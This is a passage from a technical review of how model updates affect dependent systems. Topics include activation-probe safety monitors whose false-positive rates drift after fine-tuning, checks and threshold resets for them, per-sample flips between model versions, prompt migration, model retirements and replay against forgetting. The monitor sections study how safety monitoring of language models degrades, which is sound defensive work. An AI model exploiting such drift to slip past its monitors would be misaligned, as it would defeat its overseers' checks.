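They have better evidence that the training data matters. They trained adapters for Mistral 7B on general instructions and on safety data for the same number of steps. The safety adapter moved the false-positive rate 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target as the general adapter did, on a logarithmic scale. After only 25 steps, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times the target with safety data and 1.6 times with general data. Longer training did not make the damage worse. Safety training appeared to push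 benign prompts towards the side of the probe that signals harm. Each adapter was trained only once.

### Checks after an update

Benign prompts are still benign after an update, so they do not need new labels. Shire and Kim therefore propose that engineers keep the benign prompts they used to set the threshold T and score them again with the new model. Their check fits a normal distribution to the new scores and estimates the false-positive rate as the share of that distribution above T. It raises a warning if the estimate has at least doubled or halved.

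Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the mean rises to 0.5, the estimated share flagged rises to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, the estimate becomes 6.4%. Spread matters because a threshold for rare alarms lies far out in the tail of the scores. In the study's second phase, changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. The change in mean alone did so in 73.0%.

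Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update and layer, counting a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved:

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, with Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
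| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The comparison favors the checks on the rate because it defines damage as a change in the rate, and Duan's criteria had a different purpose. It still shows that an engineer who looks only at the AUC would miss almost every such change. Counting directly worked about as well as the estimate, so assuming a normal distribution is convenient but not essential.

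### Threshold resetting and realignment

If the false-positive rate has changed, engineers can also use the stored prompts to correct it. They score 1,000 of the prompts with the updated model and choose a new T that only the ten highest scores reach. In the nine first-phase tests, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

A single reset is less exact than that average. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the number of benign examples needed to bring a false-positive rate p within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence:

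n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

For a 1% target, keeping the error within ±50% requires 1,600 examples, and keeping it within ±10% requires 40,000. By the same formula, 1,000 examples give an error of about ±63%, so one reset could easily produce a rate of 0.5% or 1.5%. Berlin's method recalibrates the whole range of scores at each release, so that each score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. For example, a score of 0.5 might always correspond to a rate of 0.1%. Other systems can then keep their thresholds when the detector changes. Berlin tested the calibration on credit-card fraud, with one detector and not across a sequence of releases.

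Resetting the threshold fixes only the number of false alarms. In the Mistral update with the largest rise, detection had climbed to 79.1% because the old threshold had become too lax. After the reset, detection fell to 35.1%, below the original 39.6%.

The stored prompts must also resemble the benign prompts that the monitor will receive. Live traffic is a risky substitute because it contains an unknown share of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among recent traffic. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, this method raised the threshold so far that detection fell to 20–32%.

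Realignment did not reliably restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim used the stored prompts to fit two kinds of map, one by regression and one restricted to rotations and reflections. They applied each map to the nine tests of each phase and to nine fine-tuned models. The AUC stayed high throughout, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the regression map and in 13 with the restricted map.

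A realignment map minimises the average error over thousands of activation values, most of which hardly affect the probe, but a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few highest benign scores. If a map moved every score 15% closer to the average benign score, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the scores would not change, but with normally distributed scores the false-positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.3%. Regression often shrinks its predictions in this way, although Shire and Kim's tests of that explanation gave mixed results. Resetting the threshold avoids the problem because it directly uses the scores that determine the false-positive rate.

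A probe may need both realignment and a new threshold after an update. Changing the threshold cannot repair a ranking that the update has damaged, but realignment did so for Duan. None of Shire and Kim's 18 tests had such damage, so they did not try realignment where it was most needed. Duan did not report the false-positive rate at the old threshold after realignment. It would be sensible to realign or retrain the probe if its AUC has fallen, and then to reset the threshold whether or not the AUC fell.

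### Where the two studies disagree

Duan's results and those of Shire and Kim appear to conflict mostly because they measured different things. Duan tested whether harmful prompts still score above benign ones, while Shire and Kim counted how many benign prompts cross a fixed threshold. Duan also reports detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, but that measure lets the threshold change to keep the rate constant. Duan's good results for quantisation therefore do not show that alarm rates stay the same at a fixed threshold, and Shire and Kim tested no quantised models. Varshney notes that some quantisation methods add offsets to activations, which could shift a probe's scores.

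The results for LoRA also conflict. Duan found a median AUC loss of 0.037, while Shire and Kim found a median of about 0.009 across nine fine-tuning runs, none of which met Duan's criteria for a failed monitor. Shire and Kim used a different model, different data and different amounts of training, and they do not explain the difference in results.

Another possible cause is the token position the probes use. Duan's probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, which may smooth out some of the drift. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token, one released update lowered the AUC by 0.048, almost a large drop by Duan's standard. They also chose new layers for that check, so it doesn't show whether token position was the cause.

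### Relative representations

Some engineers would rather build a monitor that tolerates updates than repair one after each update. (Compatibility training instead constrains the update.) Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. With 300 anchors, the monitor's input is 300 angles instead of the raw activations. Rotating all the activations, including those of the anchors, would not change the angles, so in theory this method removes the problem in the rotation argument.

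The study fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 to refuse harmful requests, using 256 or 512 examples, and measured how much AUC frozen probes lost. The "global" version joins the activations of six layers before computing the angles, and the "local" version uses one layer at a time.

| Model | Ordinary probe, points lost | Global anchors | Local anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 3.3–4.2 | 4.0–7.4 |
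| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 0.1–1.2 | 6.5–13.0 |

Global anchors helped in every setting, but local anchors made the larger model's monitor worse in every setting. The benefit of global anchors may therefore come partly from combining six layers. An ordinary probe that read all six at once would test this, but the comparison does not include one.

The rotation argument doesn't seem to explain the benefit either. These results used anchor activations from the original model. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, recomputing the anchors with the updated model should have removed the remaining loss. Recomputing global anchors made little difference in most settings, and with 512 examples on the smaller model it increased the loss from 3.3 to 5.8 points with QLoRA and from 3.6 to 6.5 with LoRA.

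The method can also transfer a monitor to an unrelated model, with uneven success. Probes that predict the correct answer to trivia questions reached an AUC of 90–94 (out of 100) on three model families not used in their development. Probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct scored 52, close to guessing, on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A new probe trained on GPT-OSS scored about 79, so the information was present but the transferred probe did not detect it. Bakker and Louizos did not measure the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, so even a monitor with global anchors may need a new threshold after an update.

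## Comparisons of released model versions and reports from systems in use

A new release of a model may change the training data, training method and size at once, and outsiders rarely know the details. They can still run the old and new versions on the same cases and count those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Finding out whether these new errors make a larger system fail requires testing the whole system or collecting reports from the people who run it.

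### The paired design

Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 80% to 85%. A paired comparison sorts the cases into four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

The update gained 100 right answers and lost 50, so 5% of all cases are negative flips. The accuracy figures alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 150, the new version's total number of errors. Testing both versions on the same cases also makes the net gain of 50 more precise, with a 95% margin of error of about 24 cases, compared with 33 if each version had been tested on a separate sample.

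*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of such losses across several kinds of model. It uses two scores. The first is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps (94% in the example), and the second is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made (67%). The second score matters when a downstream component already corrects for the old version's known errors, because those corrections don't cover new ones.

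### Flips caused by chance

Some answers flip even when nobody has tried to improve the model. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple classifiers on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Both classifiers averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second was wrong on 5.5% of the cases the first got right, though their other score implies about 9%. As they compared more pairs, the number of different test cases that flipped at least once levelled off at around 800, or 40% of the test set.

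A language model that picks its words partly at random adds another source of chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, and counted a question as changed if its share of right answers moved by more than 1.96 times the estimated standard error.

| Update | Average accuracy | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
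|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% → 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 44.9% → 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The method probably counts too many changes, because it uses one estimate of noise for every question. In the Llama comparison, a shift of two answers in ten was enough to count as a change. A question that both versions get right half the time would shift that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. Most of the changes are still probably real, because 71% of the changed Llama questions and 84% of the changed Qwen questions shifted by at least four answers in ten, which chance would produce at most 12% of the time.

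Cacioli also compared the Llama versions using a single run of each, with randomness switched off. Of the 329 questions that flipped in either direction, 83 (25%) had not changed by the ten-sample measure. The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had changed by that measure. A single run is therefore an unreliable way to measure how a model's general tendencies have changed. But all 329 flips would appear in an application that also runs without randomness.

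### Updates of open language models

The widest set of flip counts for released language models comes from Sheng and Lu, in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied six updates of open models, one of which they treated separately because the new version was so much stronger. For the other five they used six benchmarks, which makes 30 comparisons. Average accuracy rose in 29 of them, and all 30 contained negative flips. These examples show the range:

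| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | +19.6 | 152 of 2,510 (6.1%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Programming (MBPP) | +2.2 | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
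| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

Gemma's gain of 14.2 points on 3,000 questions was the difference between about 640 new right answers and 217 lost ones.

A high rate of loss can reflect lucky guesses rather than a lost ability. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. If a model guesses again on questions it first got right by luck, it will miss about three quarters of them. The updated models missed 29–47% of the GPQA questions that the old versions had answered correctly, and many of those lost answers were probably luck.

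If engineers could tell which answers were likely to have flipped, they could send those cases to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals. Some used only one version, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, for instance by measuring how much more probability the new model gave its answer than the old model gave that same answer.

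No signal worked best in every case. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence identified flips well among questions the old version had answered correctly (AUROC 0.82–0.85), but an engineer needs an answer key to know which questions those are. Over all questions the AUROC was only 0.59–0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. Comparisons between versions added information most often on programming problems. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works better for multiple choice because the answer is a single choice, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one line. Combining several comparison signals rarely beat using the best one alone.

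They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in one of three examples, by 1.8 points, or about three programming problems. They had chosen the risk signals after seeing the results, so the gain might not carry over to a new update.

### Component flips and system failures

A wrong answer from an upstream module harms a system only if something downstream depends on it. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a fraud check for expense receipts. A character-recognition model reads each receipt, and a fixed list of fake company names, such as "Nlke" and "G00gle", flags suspicious ones. They updated the model with five times as much training data, in which a quarter of the labels for certain similar characters were swapped. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0 and from 77% to 17%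 on the lower-case letter l.

The list of names did not change, but the estimated chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. Srivastava and colleagues calculated these estimates by multiplying the accuracies for the separate characters, which assumes that errors on different characters are independent. They did not run the check on receipts. The calculation shows how an improved module could break a rule that relies on the module's weakest cases, but not how often this happens in practice.

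*RAGFlip* measures how far such losses carry through to the next component when a retriever is replaced. The replacements broke some queries in all 45 settings, despite a net gain in each. With ten passages per query on the Natural Questions collection, one new retriever, E5, found a relevant passage for 1,422 queries on which the old keyword search had failed, but found none for 63 queries on which the old search had succeeded. The study also adjusted the old search one setting at a time, to see how many losses any small change might cause. These adjustments lost 20 or 23 queries on the same collection, compared with 63–97 for the three replacements.

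The losses also depend on how one defines success. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage. The replacements lost 1.9–2.4% of the old search's successes when finding one relevant passage counted as success, and 12.3–17.3% when the retriever had to find every relevant passage.

A frozen language model then answered HotpotQA questions from the retrieved passages:

| New retriever | Queries lost | Answer had been right with the old passages | Answer became wrong |
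|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 143 | 24 | 24 |
| E5 | 156 | 35 | 33 |
| SPLADE | 125 | 20 | 19 |

Most of the lost queries caused no new failures, mainly because the language model had already been answering them incorrectly. When the system had been answering correctly, losing the passage nearly always made the answer wrong. The number of flips in a component can therefore greatly overstate the number of new failures in a system, though the gap may shrink if the downstream component improves. In 1–7% of a control sample, answers also went from right to wrong when both retrievers had found a relevant passage, so some of the wrong answers in the table may have other causes.

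Keeping the old retriever alongside the new one reduced the number of lost queries. On HotpotQA, taking passages alternately from BGE and the old retriever, still ten in total, cut lost queries from 143 to 40 and raised the net gain from 604 to 669. On Natural Questions, the same method cut lost queries from 97 to 48 but reduced the net gain from 1,177 to 1,024.

### Fixed prompts on changing models

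A prompt is also a downstream component, since its author adjusts it to the way one model responds. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept two prompts fixed while changing the model. With both prompts, a language model grades a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. With UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly. With EXAM, a model first writes a set of questions for each query, and the passage is then graded by how well it answers them. The table gives the percentage of grades that exactly matched those of human assessors on one of two test sets.

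| Model | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 55.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.1 | 56.4 |

Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini worsened performance with one prompt and improved it with the other, so users could not have predicted both effects from a single benchmark score for the new model.

Some individual grades became wrong even when the average improved. Under UMBRELA, agreement with human grades rose on both test sets between two versions of Gemini Flash Lite, yet 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong. For the GPT update, the figure was 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of the older model's correct grades, but they only make sense as percentages of all grades. GPT-4o Mini had matched the human grade in 56–60% of cases, so losing 28% of those matches would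 lower the score by at most 17 points, but it fell by 20 to 22. If 28% of all grades went from right to wrong, the update lost about half of the older model's correct grades.

Average scores varied by less than 0.1 points across three repeated runs of each Gemini Flash model, so random variation is unlikely to explain changes of 20 points. The stable averages are weaker evidence that individual grades are stable, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. The smaller flip rates, such as the 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, may therefore include considerable noise. A grade also counts as wrong even if it is only one step from the human grade.

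Yu and colleagues did not rewrite the prompts for the newer models, so their results measure breakage but not how much of it rewriting them could fix.

### Two companies' migrations

The developers of Tursio, a search application for business databases, did try such a repair. Tursio uses a language model to turn an employee's question into database operations. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, report how its prompts fared on a suite of automatic tests:

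| Model | Prompts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Old | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | Old | 98% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Old | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Rewritten | 100% |

The newer models sometimes left out an instruction to sort by date for questions about a trend "over time". They also treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.5-preview added remarks such as "could not find" that the next program in the chain could not read. OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows instructions more literally and is less likely to infer unstated rules. The developers therefore expanded their prompts, some from a few lines to a page, to specify the output format, the rules for column names and the treatment of missing filters, and to include worked examples.

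By the retraining test, the new model still had the abilities that the application needed, because rewriting the prompts reversed the whole drop. But the evidence is limited. Tripathi and colleagues do not give the number of tests, and the old prompts had probably been refined against the same tests until every one passed on GPT-4-32k. If so, almost any other model would have scored lower at first. Small failure rates can still matter in this system, because each question leads to 33 model calls on average. If one bad call were enough to spoil an answer, a failure rate of 0.1% per call would spoil about 3% of answers.

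The first migration took a couple of months. The developers then built a separate set of 110 questions drawn from real use. Running these questions on each new model before changing any prompts cut the work to a couple of weeks.

Prompts written for one model can still work on its replacement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers customer-service questions and handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tried the existing prompt on eleven candidate models. Two could not keep to the required output format, and a third needed extra examples to do so. Most of the rest gave more correct answers than the old model. Qwen3-32B, which became the main replacement, scored about 10 percentage points higher on Verint's own questions and 6 points higher on a public set. Adapting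 the prompt to Nova 2 Lite, another finalist, produced no clear improvement, whether done by hand or automatically.

Verint could reject the models that worked badly, but a customer cannot do this when its provider changes a model without notice. Casey and colleagues also compared averages and did not count flips, so their replacement may have lost some answers that Claude 3 Haiku had right. The case still helps balance the reports that were written because something went wrong.

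### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Companies that offer models over the internet often let customers pin a version, usually by requesting the model under a name that includes a date. Pinning protects an application from unannounced changes until the provider shuts that version down, after which every request to it fails. Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep running it for as long as they like.

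As of late 2026, OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated (still usable, with a retirement date) or shut down, and notifies affected customers by email. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, summarises the notice that three providers promise:

| Provider | Generally available models | Preview models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months, or three for specialised variants | As little as two weeks |
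| Anthropic | At least 60 days | No separate period given |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date, which may later move | At least two weeks |

Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but an application cannot call a model that is only in storage.

Pinned versions can be withdrawn soon after release. In an email posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of a search model for 23 July 2026, about 16 months after the date in the model's name, 11 March 2025. The recommended replacement can also change in the meantime. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page advised users of the image model gpt-image-1-mini to move to gpt-image-2 by 1 December. A later version recommended gpt-image-2.6 instead.

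Kim looked for the effects of model retirements in public code on GitHub, and matched 5,139 code changes to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these changes, 3,933 involved models that had already been shut down. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the moves away from those models came after the shutdown date.

That does not mean 82% of the applications broke. Two people read a sample of the changes and classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a working product. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% only tidied lists of models. Some of the applications may not have been in use. The search also missed developers who did not name the old model when describing the change or who abandoned their projects.

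Longer notice may reduce late moves. For three Anthropic models retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, 86–98% of moves were late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The pattern has exceptions, such as an OpenAI vision model with six months' notice and 97% late moves. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness was moderate and could be due to chance (−0.53, p = 0.06).

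The descriptions of the changes include first-hand accounts of failure. One developer wrote that "every outreach draft 404'd", meaning each request returned a "not found" error. Other failures were silent because the application caught the error and substituted something else. For example, one dog-identification feature returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The readers found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine cases. Some developers changed the model's name and found that the replacement rejected a setting the old model had accepted.

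In most of these accounts the immediate cause was a missing model or a rejected setting, so they are weak evidence about how often a working replacement breaks an application by answering differently, which was the problem at Tursio. Few of the developers seem to have checked for that. Any kind of evaluation or regression test was mentioned in 4.5% of the descriptions, and a change to a prompt in 8%. About 93% of the changes replaced the model's name without adding or using a layer of code that makes models easier to switch.

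## Replay in training on task sequences

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the training that produces an update, so forgetting one of those tasks raises the training loss. It acts earlier than rewriting a prompt or resetting a threshold, which repair a component after an update has changed its inputs.

### The replay procedure

A replay method needs rules for what to store, how to draw from the store and how often to do so. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, give all three for a real robot that learned five tasks with one arm. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. People recorded 500 demonstrations of each task by remote control, and training went as follows:

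1. The model trained on the first task for 4,000 steps, with 128 examples in each step.
2. A buffer kept 100 of that task's demonstrations, chosen at random. Its total size stayed the same as tasks arrived, so it held 50 demonstrations per task after the second task and 20 after the fifth.
3. On later tasks, each step had a 20% chance of drawing all its examples from the buffer. Otherwise it used the new task's data.
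4. Each later task took 5,000 steps instead of 4,000, so that the new task still received about 4,000 of them.

Replay therefore added 25% to the training time of each later task. The mixing ratio does not depend on the size of the buffer, since a fifth of the steps can come from a buffer of 100 demonstrations or of just one.

Replay is almost as old as the discovery of catastrophic forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins had networks rehearse old items alongside new ones. He also tried rehearsing random inputs, each paired with the output the network gave for it before the new training. CLEAR, a reinforcement learning method that Rolnick and colleagues published in 2019, splits training evenly between new and stored experience. It also penalises the agent when its outputs on stored experience differ from those it gave when it recorded that experience.

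### Gradient constraints

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory, or GEM, stores old examples but uses them only to check each update. Let g be the gradient on the new task and g_k the gradient on the stored examples of task k. GEM replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies

g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

A small step against g̃ then raises none of the old losses on the stored examples, to first order. With one earlier task, GEM leaves g alone if the two gradients do not conflict. If they do, it projects the conflict away:

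g̃ = g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old

With several earlier tasks, removing one conflict can create another. Suppose g = (−1, 0.5) and two old tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6). Only the first conflicts with g, but projection turns g into (0, 0.5), which conflicts with the second. GEM therefore finds the vector closest to g that conflicts with none of the old tasks. Here that vector is (0, 0), so the step leaves the model unchanged. Large models have far more possible update directions than this two-dimensional example. GEM must compute a gradient for every earlier task whenever it checks a step, so the computation per check grows with the number of tasks.

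### Two robot studies

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Pi0 and GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm learns suites of ten household tasks. Both models have about 3 billion weights and had already trained on large collections of images, text and robot recordings. With 1,000 moments per task stored for replay, about 20% of the data, the success rate on old tasks fell by an average of 3 percentage points for GR00T and rose by 2 for Pi0. Three small models without such pretraining lost 13 to 25 points.

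Zhu and colleagues used Pi0.5, a related model, and first trained it on the five real tasks in sequence without replay. By the end, it scored 20.0 out of 100 at stacking bowls and 0.0 at hanging a cup, the first two tasks. The scores include partial credit. Stacking a bowl has four stages, the first of which is only to bring the gripper near the bowl, and 20.0 is less than the credit for one stage. The average score on the first four tasks fell from 99 just after the model learned them to 18 at the end.

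The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because their conditions differed. Liu and colleagues also trained without replay, and their models forgot nearly as much. The table shows the points lost on old tasks in one LIBERO suite, in which the robot puts groceries in a basket.

| Model | No replay | Smallest buffer | Middle buffer | Largest buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, simulated | 69.6 | 51.1 | 4.3 | −1.1 |
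| GR00T, simulated | 75.2 | 75.0 | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| Pi0.5, real robot | 81.0 | 9.0 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

(The simulated figures average the loss over all later stages of training, while the real ones compare only the end of training with the score just after learning.)

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because the tasks resemble each other, benchmark data may already be in a model's pretraining data, and some researchers compute the scale of the robot's movements from all tasks in advance, including those it has not yet trained on. These are good reasons for caution about simulated scores, but they can explain only a small difference here because forgetting without replay was severe in both settings.

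The larger difference is at the smallest buffer, where the real robot forgot much less. The most likely reason is that the two studies stored different units of data. Liu and colleagues kept ten isolated moments per task, while Zhu and colleagues' rounding rule implies that their smallest buffer kept one whole demonstration per task. At 30 frames a second, even a ten-second demonstration contains 300 moments. The models, tasks and scoring also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

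Pretraining matters most when the buffer is small. With the largest buffer, a version of Pi0 trained from scratch did not forget either, but its average success rate was 66%, compared with 86% for the fully pretrained version. A larger model may also help, since among versions trained from scratch, the smallest lost 11 points on old tasks and the largest gained 5.

How often the robot replayed old data mattered more than how much of it was stored. With a buffer holding 20% of one task's data and 20% of steps used for replay, the robot gained 1.5 points on old tasks. Cutting the buffer a hundredfold, to 0.2%, led to a loss of 9 points instead, while cutting the share of replay steps fourfold, to 5%, led to a loss of 21. At a 50% share, old tasks gained 8.7 points, but the robot learned new tasks less well, which may have left them more room to improve once they became old tasks.

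The best ratio also depends on the tasks. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks in a sequence of ten, a 20% replay share no longer protected the two-armed skills. They raised it to 30% and drew two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones, which kept the average loss to 2.7 points. They used only one random seed, so small differences between settings mean little, but a fall from 99 to 18 is too large to be noise.

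### Short movements in the buffer

Uniform sampling fills a replay buffer mostly with frames from the longest parts of a task. In one LIBERO task, reaching for a drawer handle takes 85% of a demonstration and pulling it takes 15%, so a buffer of 110 frames would hold about 94 frames of reaching and 16 of pulling. If the robot then reached the handle in 99% of attempts but pulled it properly in only half of those, it would open the drawer about half the time.

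Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PHASER*, call this problem phase starvation. Their method splits each demonstration into phases and gives each phase an equal share of the buffer, which here would be 55 frames each. It also replays some phases more than others, according to

priority = context similarity × [action difference − ½ (1 − action difference)]

PHASER gives the highest priority to old phases that look like the current task but need different movements, since new training is most likely to overwrite them. It replays each phase with probability proportional to exp(priority / 0.25). Suppose two old phases each have a context similarity of 0.8, with action differences of 0.7 and 0.1. Their priorities are 0.44 and −0.28, so PHASER replays the first about 18 times as often.

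The table shows the percentage success rate over ten tasks at the end of training. MIR is an earlier method that replays the examples whose loss would increase most after a trial update.

| Model and LIBERO suite | Uniform replay | MIR | Priorities only | PHASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA 7B, Goal | 77.6 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 87.8 |
| OpenVLA 7B, Long | 54.6 | 82.2 | 23.4 | 85.8 |
| QwenGR00T 3B, Goal | 51.6 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 78.0 |
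| QwenGR00T 3B, Long | 31.4 | 29.8 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| QwenOFT 3B, Goal | 39.4 | 73.6 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| QwenOFT 3B, Long | 33.0 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 51.6 |

PHASER beat uniform replay in every comparison, by 10 to 40 points, and beat MIR by 2 to 19 points. It increased training time by about 3–5%, while MIR increased it by 7–27%.

The evidence that starvation was the cause is weaker. In five of the six settings, priorities alone came within 7 points of the full method, so most of the gain in those settings did not need equal shares. In the sixth, equal shares made a large difference, and priorities alone did worse than uniform replay. Chen and colleagues also measured the error in each phase after uniform replay. Shorter phases did not tend to have larger errors, though they would be expected to if starvation were the cause.

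In another test, removing all stored frames of each task's first phase cut success from 48.6% to 16.0%. This shows that leaving out a whole phase is harmful, but the first phase is usually the approach to an object, which is rarely brief. The method also depends on sensible phase boundaries. With boundaries found automatically, OpenVLA scored 63.6% on the Goal suite, 14 points below uniform replay, although results in the other settings changed much less.

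### Language models as their own source of replay

Companies that release language models rarely publish the training data, so someone who fine-tunes such a model has no old examples to store. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use the model's own writing instead. They freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and let it generate text from nothing but a marker for the start of a document. They then minimise

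total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replayed text

where λ sets the strength of replay. The replay loss can ask the model to predict each word of the generated text, or it can penalise any difference between its probabilities for the next word and those of the frozen copy. For generated text, both push the weights in the same direction on average, but the second is less noisy because it uses every probability and not just the word that happened to come up.

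In one test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort digits, then do modular addition. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay but stayed intact with it. Marek and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Penalising changes in its probabilities on text it had generated almost eliminated the fall in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

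Text from another model's training data worked equally well with that penalty. Training the model to predict the borrowed text word by word instead caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the borrowed text was also new material to learn.

Replay cannot help if the model has no room for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained two models of 6 million weights mainly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. The model first trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model of this size can hold only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Many released models are trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight, so this problem could affect models in practical use. But most of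 the experiments used models below 50 million weights and a single new task.

Replay can also save computing time. A low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate without much forgetting.

### Cheap storage

Researchers usually test replay with tiny buffers, often about 4% of the old data. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, consider this limit unrealistic. They quote prices of more than $30 an hour to rent a server with eight A100 processors and less than $25 a month to store a terabyte. They trained image classifiers on 100 kinds of object, ten at a time, and varied the amount of old data kept for replay. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

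| Method | 4% kept | 40% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 48.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| DER, which enlarges the network for each task | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Retraining from scratch on the same data | 46.2 | 70.0 | 78.9 |

DER's 15-point lead disappears when storage is plentiful, so much of the benefit of elaborate methods may come from the artificial limit on memory. But keeping everything means that old examples make up 90% of the training data by the tenth task, and the network becomes slow to learn anything new. This is why retraining from scratch does better, at 80%. Rolnick and colleagues had also found that too much stored experience can hinder new learning.

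To reduce the problem, Cho and colleagues move the 80% of weights with the weakest training signal halfway back to their pre-task values early in each new task, then average the weights over the rest of training. This raised accuracy at 80% storage from 75.7% to 77.7%.

Training time grows with the amount of data replayed, even when storage is cheap. Replaying old data also isn't an option for someone who never had it, or who isn't allowed to keep it for reasons of privacy or ownership.

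### Rehearsal inside a frozen world model

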